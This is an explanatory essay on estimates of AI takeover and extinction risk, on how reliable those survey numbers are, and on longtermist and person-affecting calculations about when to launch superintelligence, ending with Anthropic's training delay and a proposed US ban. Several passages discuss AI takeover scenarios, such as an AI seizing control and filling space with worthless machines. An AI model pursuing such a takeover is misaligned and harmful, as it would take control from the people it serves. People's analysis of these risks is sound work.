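The entries in the last column cover different outcomes, so readers can't use that column alone to rank these people by pessimism. Christiano's statement is about takeover, which humans might survive, while Hinton's estimate is about extinction. In *My views on "doom"* (2023), Christiano had already given separate probabilities for such events. He gave 22% to an AI takeover, 20% to most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and 46% to humanity somehow irreversibly messing up its future in that time. His "probability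 of doom" could therefore more than double depending on which event the term meant, without any change in his opinions.

Human extinction might not be an existential catastrophe, because another species might later develop a civilisation. MacAskill thinks this would more likely than not happen before Earth became uninhabitable, if most other mammals survived. The 2023 debate between sceptics and worried experts used a definition that counts extinction but excludes many AI takeovers. Under that definition, humanity must either die out or spend at least a million years with a population under a million or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover that left a few million people alive and the economy booming would therefore not count.

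Other estimates are for much smaller events, which are sometimes also called catastrophes. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a 2026 study in which a panel of 272 experts counted losses above $100 billion as a catastrophe, even if nobody died. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance to AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, but called this a "major harm event" rather than a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that researchers acknowledged in September 2026 a "non-zero" chance of AI killing off humanity within a decade, which is even less informative because many of the sceptics could agree to it.

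### Estimates for lock-in

Researchers rarely estimate how likely the future is to become fixed in some other way. MacAskill and Assadi think civilisation is reasonably likely to enter a state this century that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. In *Beyond Existential Risk* they call this "at least as likely as extinction", but they give no figure for extinction there. Someone who accepted the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI, and thought other causes negligible, could therefore accept that comparison while giving lock-in only a 1% chance.

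MacAskill makes a more precise claim in an essay for Forethought. He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and here it measures how uncertain the future's value is. If V is that value and H is everything that happens by 2100, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(V) = E[\operatorname{Var}(V \mid H)] + \operatorname{Var}(E[V \mid H])$$

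The left side is today's uncertainty. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that will remain in 2100, averaged over the ways this century might go. The last term is the uncertainty that this century's events will settle, which MacAskill thinks is about a third of the total.

Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances, so that the variance is 2,500. If there is a one-third chance that events this century will settle the matter completely, and the odds otherwise stay the same, the variance will fall to about 1,667 on average. It will fall by about the same amount if events this century are certain to shift the odds from 50–50 to about 79–21, one way or the other. MacAskill's figure is compatible with either an all-important event that will probably not happen or an important one that certainly will but leaves the outcome quite uncertain.

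A fall in variance does not mean that the future will be less extreme, since every future in the example is still worth 0 or 100. The claim is about how soon the future's course becomes settled, so someone could accept it while expecting all possible futures to be mediocre.

The example can also test the second half of MacAskill's claim. Suppose extinction or AI takeover this century has probability e and makes the future worth 0, and that otherwise the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Learning whether the disaster happened then removes a fraction e/(1 + e) of the variance. A 10% risk removes about 9%, and only a risk above 20% would account for more than half of the one-third in MacAskill's claim. His claim is therefore consistent with quite a high risk of disaster, but it would be hard to reconcile with the views of Yudkowsky and Soares if superintelligence is likely this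 century. MacAskill presents the one-third figure as his own view and doesn't derive it from a model.

### How much the numbers are worth

People who fear AI may be more likely to answer surveys about it. AI Impacts tried to prevent this bias by paying respondents and sending an invitation that didn't mention risk. Only about 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about the subject little or very little, the median probability given to extinction or similar disempowerment was still 5%. This is good evidence that activists did not produce the result, although it can't rule out every difference between the 15% who replied and the 85% who didn't.

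Other samples are much less representative. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group in which three-quarters gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. In the AI Impacts survey, only 38% gave them at least a 10% chance. The choice of whom to ask can therefore make AI look far more or less dangerous.

The wording of the questions is a more serious problem. AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely this was to happen because humans could not control AI, and the median was 10%. The second outcome is part of the first, so it can't be more likely, but mentioning a cause probably made it easier to imagine.

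Examples can have a much larger effect. In a study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when they first saw the odds of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that someone who meant one in a million would have entered 0% or 1% in its survey, not 5%. That seems right for AI researchers, who are used to numbers, but nobody has tested them in the same way.

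Forecasters' track records help surprisingly little in deciding whose estimates to trust. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects, and a person's accuracy did not correlate with their views on existential risk. The mistakes about AI also weaken the sceptics' position less than they might seem to, because the sceptics in the 2023 debate already expected very powerful AI by 2100. Their low estimates depended more on what they thought would happen afterwards.

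Even in 2100, it may not be clear who was right. Someone who starts out finding the sceptics' 0.12% and the worried group's 20% equally plausible should be only about 56% confident in the sceptics' figure if no catastrophe has happened by then, because both groups thought this was the most likely result.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on these probabilities. They say that trust in a forecast can rest on the frequency of similar past events, a well-tested theory or the forecaster's record on comparable questions, and that forecasts of human extinction from AI have none of these. AI Impacts answers that every policy relies on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unspoken ones. It also points out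 that its surveys disproved the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

The reply shows that governments have to judge the risk, but not that they should treat 5% as a measurement. These surveys give very weak support to a rule that would be sensible at 5% but foolish at 0.4%. Comparing two answers from the same person is somewhat more useful, because a habit of giving high or low numbers should affect both, so the fivefold difference between slow and rapid progress is more informative than either the 2% or the 10%. But people who see both scenarios side by side may feel they should give different answers, so an experiment that showed each person only one would be a better test.

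## How the stakes are weighed, and what follows for priorities

Nobody can measure the chance of annihilation or a terrible lock-in well enough to settle what people should do about it. Some philosophers think a rough estimate is enough. They argue that if the far future could contain an enormous number of lives, even a tiny improvement in its prospects is worth more than almost anything else we could achieve.

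### Astronomical waste and strong longtermism

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has roughly 10¹³ stars. With a planet-sized computer around each star, a civilisation could run about 10³⁸ simulated human lives per century, so each second of delay means the loss of about 10²⁹ potential lives. If each star instead supported ten billion biological humans, the loss would still be more than ten trillion lives a second.

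Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than avoiding delay, because galaxies last for billions of years. If their resources stay usable for one billion years, a delay of ten million years wastes 1% of them, which is no worse than a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of losing everything. A ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of existential catastrophe by more than one in 100 million. The calculation assumes that it is good to create happy people and that their well-being adds up without limit.

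In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill apply this reasoning to priorities. They argue that in the most important decisions, such as how a society spends its money, any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, meaning everything after about a century from now. They also argue that such options do far more good in the far future than before it. Their benchmark for near-term good is bed nets, which prevent malaria and save a life for about $4,000. The table gives their estimates of lives saved per $100 for three possible numbers of future lives.

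| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making superintelligence safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bed nets (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The smallest estimate of the future, ten billion people per century for a million years, leaves out space settlement and digital minds. On that estimate, only work on AI safety still does more good per dollar than bed nets, and it has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. They admit that no hard data support these figures. But even on the smallest estimate, their figure for the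 value of AI safety work would have to be 4,000 times too high for that work to do only as much good as bed nets.

### Thorstad on high risk and small futures

People who think that humanity is in great danger usually conclude that reducing the danger is extremely valuable. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that high risk can have the opposite effect. Suppose that every century of human life has the value v and brings the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future after this century is then v(1 − r)/r, which at a risk of 20% is only four centuries' worth. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f adds

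$$fr\left(v+\frac{v(1-r)}{r}\right)=fv$$

Eliminating this century's risk completely is worth one extra century, whether that risk is 20% or 2%. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove but a shorter expected future to save, and the two effects cancel out.

The result changes if the danger is temporary. If risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.01%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth only three. Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom or wealth would make humanity safe soon enough. In one economic model, rich societies spend heavily on safety because extra consumption matters less to them. Thorstad replies that the main dangers come from new technology, not consumption, and that each country would rather leave the spending to others.

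He sets aside the possibility that matters most here, that AI itself could end the dangerous period. Suppose the risk this century is 20%, and survivors have a 10% chance of reaching a permanently secure state where the risk is 0.01% per century. Otherwise it stays at 20%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 20 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if security is impossible. So the objection has little force against someone who gives even a modest probability to lasting safety. But that person has to believe that an intelligence explosion could lead to the near-perfect security that lock-in requires.

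Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, also criticises how other researchers calculate the value of reducing existential risk. Bostrom wrote that reducing it by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, assuming that humanity could last a billion years on Earth. Thorstad points out that even a millionth of a percentage point chance of lasting that long would require a risk of no more than about two in a million per century. Removing one danger also brings less benefit when others remain. By one estimate, spending $250 billion on biosecurity would cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If total existential risk is 20% per century and the spending reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost per year of life rises to between $35,000 and $100,000.

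Thorstad's other correction concerns population. Demographers project that if women eventually have 1.66 children each on average, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. With 30 billion future lives, Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI safety falls to 0.03 lives per $100, about the same as for bed nets. This seriously challenges the assumption that humanity will fill the space available to it. The challenge is weaker if AI leads to a large population of digital minds, which Thorstad leaves out, because their number would not depend on how many children people want.

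### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Suppose you can save 1,000 lives for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves 1,000 times as many lives on average, but if you take it, you will almost certainly save no one and the 1,000 people will die. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it always recommends such gambles when the prize is large enough. Greaves and MacAskill consider fanaticism one of the most plausible reasons their argument could fail.

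They answer that the alternatives also have unattractive consequences. Someone who can save 1,000 lives for certain could be offered a gamble that is 10% less likely to succeed but would save ten times as many people, then another on the same terms, and so on. Each exchange looks like an improvement, yet after about 260 of them the chance of success is one in a trillion. Anyone who rejects the final gamble must either refuse one of the exchanges, and hold that no larger prize would make up for the slightly lower chance at that step, or accept that a series of improvements can make things worse.

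They also think that societies don't face such extreme odds. By their figures, spending $1 billion on AI safety has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million chance of death, and people wear helmets to reduce that smaller risk. But a donor who gives $10,000 lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one in ten billion, and people base few everyday decisions on odds that small. The worry about fanaticism therefore applies much more to a single donor than to a government. It also applies to estimates of the size of the future, since assigning a 0.01% probability to humans filling the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives.

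Someone might also refuse to add up very small chances of benefit across many people. The philosopher Karri Heikkinen argues that strong longtermism depends heavily on how we combine benefits to different individuals. Greaves and MacAskill reply that one person's vote or attendance at an important protest also brings only a tiny expected benefit to anyone else, yet people sometimes have a duty to take part. They concede that voting doesn't require leaving identifiable people to die, whereas funding AI safety instead of medicine might.

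### Whether survival is good

Survival might also lead to suffering on a far larger scale than any in history, a danger often called a suffering risk or s-risk. Bostrom assumed in 2003 that most future lives would be worth living, since a civilisation able to settle space could provide at least decent conditions. But those in power might not choose to provide them, and a sadistic ruler might want people to suffer. A superintelligence or its owner could also create huge numbers of digital workers, and if these workers were conscious, those in power might not care about their welfare.

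A small chance of a very bad future can change whether survival is good on average. Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 90% chance of a future worth 100 and a 10% chance of one worth −500. Survival is then worth 40 on average. If the bad future is worth −1,000 instead, survival is worth −10, and preventing a painless extinction would do more harm than good. Nobody knows how likely or how bad such futures are, so confidence that survival is good on average rests mostly on judgement.

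This doubt affects some kinds of work more than others. Deflecting an asteroid makes every surviving future more likely, good or bad, while preventing a cruel dictatorship or protecting digital minds makes the surviving futures better. In the example, replacing half the chance of the terrible future with an empty one adds 25 to the expected value if the terrible future is worth −500, and 50 if it is worth −1,000. People who disagree about whether survival is good overall can still agree that improving the surviving futures is valuable.

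### Replacement civilisations

Human extinction may also destroy less value than the number of lost human lives suggests, because others might use the resources. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill estimates about a 50% chance that alien civilisations would eventually settle our part of the universe if life from Earth never did. He also thinks another species would probably rebuild civilisation if most other mammals survived. If each chance is 50%, the chance that nobody replaces us is 50% × 50% = 25%. If the replacements were as valuable as we would have been, the expected loss would be 75% smaller.

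On these assumptions, extinction would still be bad, but only a quarter as bad as it first appears. If the replacements were half as valuable as us, they would make up for 37.5% of the loss. If they were over a third more valuable than us, human extinction would be an improvement in the very long run. The estimate also depends on the cause of extinction, since a disaster that killed all mammals would make a replacement from Earth much less likely.

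An AI takeover differs from extinction by another cause because the AI would probably go on to build its own civilisation, whether or not it killed everyone. The takeover matters for the long-run future only if that civilisation is worse than the one humans would have run. Suppose a human-run future is worth 100 on average. If the AI's is worth 90, the loss is 10, less than the 25 lost through extinction from another cause. If the AI fills space with worthless machines and leaves no room for anyone else, all 100 is lost, four times as much as in the other extinction.

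People who think that only extinction has predictable effects on the far future can worry about AI takeover for the far future's sake only if they judge that one civilisation would be better than another. MacAskill sees no strong reason to allow this judgement between humans and AI but not between a world led by the United States and one led by China. One reply is that human-run futures resemble one another far more than any of them resembles an AI-run one. That may be true on average, but Davidson's worst case, a sadistic human ruler, would be an exception.

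### A calculation for people alive today

These arguments about replacement don't reduce the harm to the people an AI would kill. On a person-affecting view, which counts benefits and harms to people who exist or will exist anyway, annihilation is terrible because it cuts short about eight billion lives. But on this view, the benefits superintelligence could bring those people also matter a great deal.

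Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. People alive today have on average about 40 years left. If superintelligence led to medicine that kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching it raises life expectancy if

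$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends on how much life the technology adds. If it raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

This simple version offers only two choices, to launch now or never. Bostrom then allows people to wait while researchers make AI safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ the rate afterwards, and s the yearly rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

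$$p^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+s}$$

Before that point, another year of waiting saves more expected life than it loses. The table applies this formula with his death rates of 2.5% and 0.07%.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
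| 50% | launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow safety progress makes waiting nearly useless, and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. The longest delays come in between.

The death rate in this calculation overstates the harm of waiting. Bostrom gets 2.5% a year by spreading each person's average of 40 remaining years into a constant risk. But he also says 170,000 people die a day, which is about 62 million a year, or only 0.8% of the world's population, because most people alive today are fairly young. At that rate, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year rises from eight months to about a decade. This correction makes the argument for short delays much weaker, though there is still a case against waiting forever.

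### Refinements to the calculation

People may care less about years in the distant future. Discounting them by 3% a year lengthens the eight-month delay in the table to 2.6 years, because the centuries after a successful launch count for less. But if life after launch would be much better than life now, discounting can favour an earlier launch, since impatient people want the better life sooner. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them, and this aversion to risk favours waiting.

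Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up sharply once researchers have a complete AGI system, because they could test it directly and use its abilities to help with alignment. The speedup would last until the easier problems ran out. In many versions of this model, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If developers can run safety tests, the length of the pause should depend on the results.

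The best launch date also differs from person to person. Someone who is old, seriously ill or very poor has less to lose from a failed launch and may not live to see a later one. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore favour an earlier launch. But if a breakthrough in anti-ageing medicine came without superintelligence, people would lose much less by waiting. Bostrom suggests that if people learned that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, a delay of 50 years might make sense.

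### What the calculation leaves out

Bostrom deliberately excludes future generations, the moral status of digital minds and several more exotic questions, and he says that his results do not imply any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accuses him of setting himself up to promote rapid AI development and then, when challenged, say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. But Bostrom states the paper's limits openly. He says in the abstract that he takes a person-affecting stance, and his finding that high probabilities of catastrophe "are often worth accepting" applies only within models built on that stance. Philosophers often work out the consequences of a view they don't fully share, and doing so here shows how much depends on whether future people count.

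Häggström's objection about consent is stronger. A patient who has risky surgery has agreed to it, whereas most people have never been asked whether they would risk everyone's life for a chance to live for centuries. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone launches superintelligence. He also expects most people to reject the trade even at a risk far below 95%. Many want their families, cultures and species to continue, and the formula gives no weight to this. It treats eight billion deaths in one day the same as eight billion separate deaths if the years lost are equal.

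Bostrom considers people's love for their relatives. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake, and he thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. Häggström points out that this covers only relatives who are already alive.

Other critics object that the calculation ignores fates worse than death. Suppose launching superintelligence has a 10% chance of producing 1,400 years of life as bad as the good outcome is good. The break-even risk of annihilation then falls from 97% to 77%. If that life is ten times as bad, launching is a mistake even with no risk of annihilation.

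### When priorities conflict

Preventing annihilation has the broadest support of any priority, because annihilation would kill everyone alive and might also ruin the long-run future. Preventing a bad lock-in matters most to people who give great weight to future generations or to extreme suffering. Delaying irreversible choices appeals to people who don't know which outcome to aim for, but it helps only if later decision-makers are wiser or better informed. Greaves and MacAskill suggest funding research, or saving money in a fund to spend when a better opportunity appears.

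Work on present harms such as malaria has the advantage of measurable results. Accepting longtermism need not mean neglecting these harms in every decision. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, note that the standard case for longtermism concerns small sets of risks and choices. Greaves and MacAskill also deny that their view would justify atrocities for the sake of future people, partly because there is almost always another way to achieve a similar benefit.

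A worldwide ban on advanced AI shows how preventing annihilation can conflict with preventing lock-in. Bostrom warns that the powerful system of control needed to enforce a pause could move the world towards totalitarianism. Suppose, with invented figures, that the options are these:

| Policy | Chance that AI kills everyone | Chance of permanent dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | 20% | 5% |
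| Strictly enforced worldwide ban | 5% | 15% |

The ban is better unless permanent dictatorship is more than 1.5 times as bad as annihilation. For people alive today, the ban looks better, since most would presumably rather live under a dictator than die. For the long run, whether the ban is better depends on what the AI would do after taking over. If a dictatorship would destroy 95% of the future's value and the AI would make the future worthless, the ban is still better. If the AI's civilisation would instead be half as good as a free human one, dictatorship is 1.9 times as bad as the takeover, and the ban makes things worse. A very cruel dictatorship could also exceed the 1.5 threshold, even for people alive today.

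Supporters of a ban could try to avoid the conflict by making the ban temporary and limiting what inspectors may monitor. A pause by a leading company needs no new system of control. Bostrom finds this kind of pause the most attractive because it ends when a competitor catches up, but that also limits how long it can last.

### Anthropic's delay and the proposed US ban

Anthropic tried a pause of this kind at the end of 2026. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

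The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the training delay in "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" (December 2026). Its median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. If the delay postponed life-saving medicine by the same amount, about 425,000 people might die who would otherwise have lived. Counting only people alive today, the delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the risk of annihilation by more than about one in 20,000. By the reasoning of *Astronomical Waste*, if resources last a billion years, a cut of about one in 150 billion would be enough. Whether the delay cuts the risk by either amount depends much more on what Anthropic achieves in the six weeks than on the two or three days.

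In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that would go much further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI..." (November 2026). The bill has not become law.

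A permanent ban would be hard to justify on Bostrom's person-affecting calculation unless the risk of annihilation were extremely high or other research could greatly extend life. On the longtermist view he took in 2003, it could be a disaster if it stopped humanity from ever settling space. A long but temporary ban would do very little harm on the longtermist view if it made the eventual launch safer. But a law in one country might mainly shift development to other countries, and an exemption for national security could move it into the military.

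In November, Casar said that a narrower ban, covering AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would directly target an intelligence explosion while still letting people use existing AI in medicine. Legislators would have to decide how much help from AI counts as AI building its successor, since AI already does part of that work.
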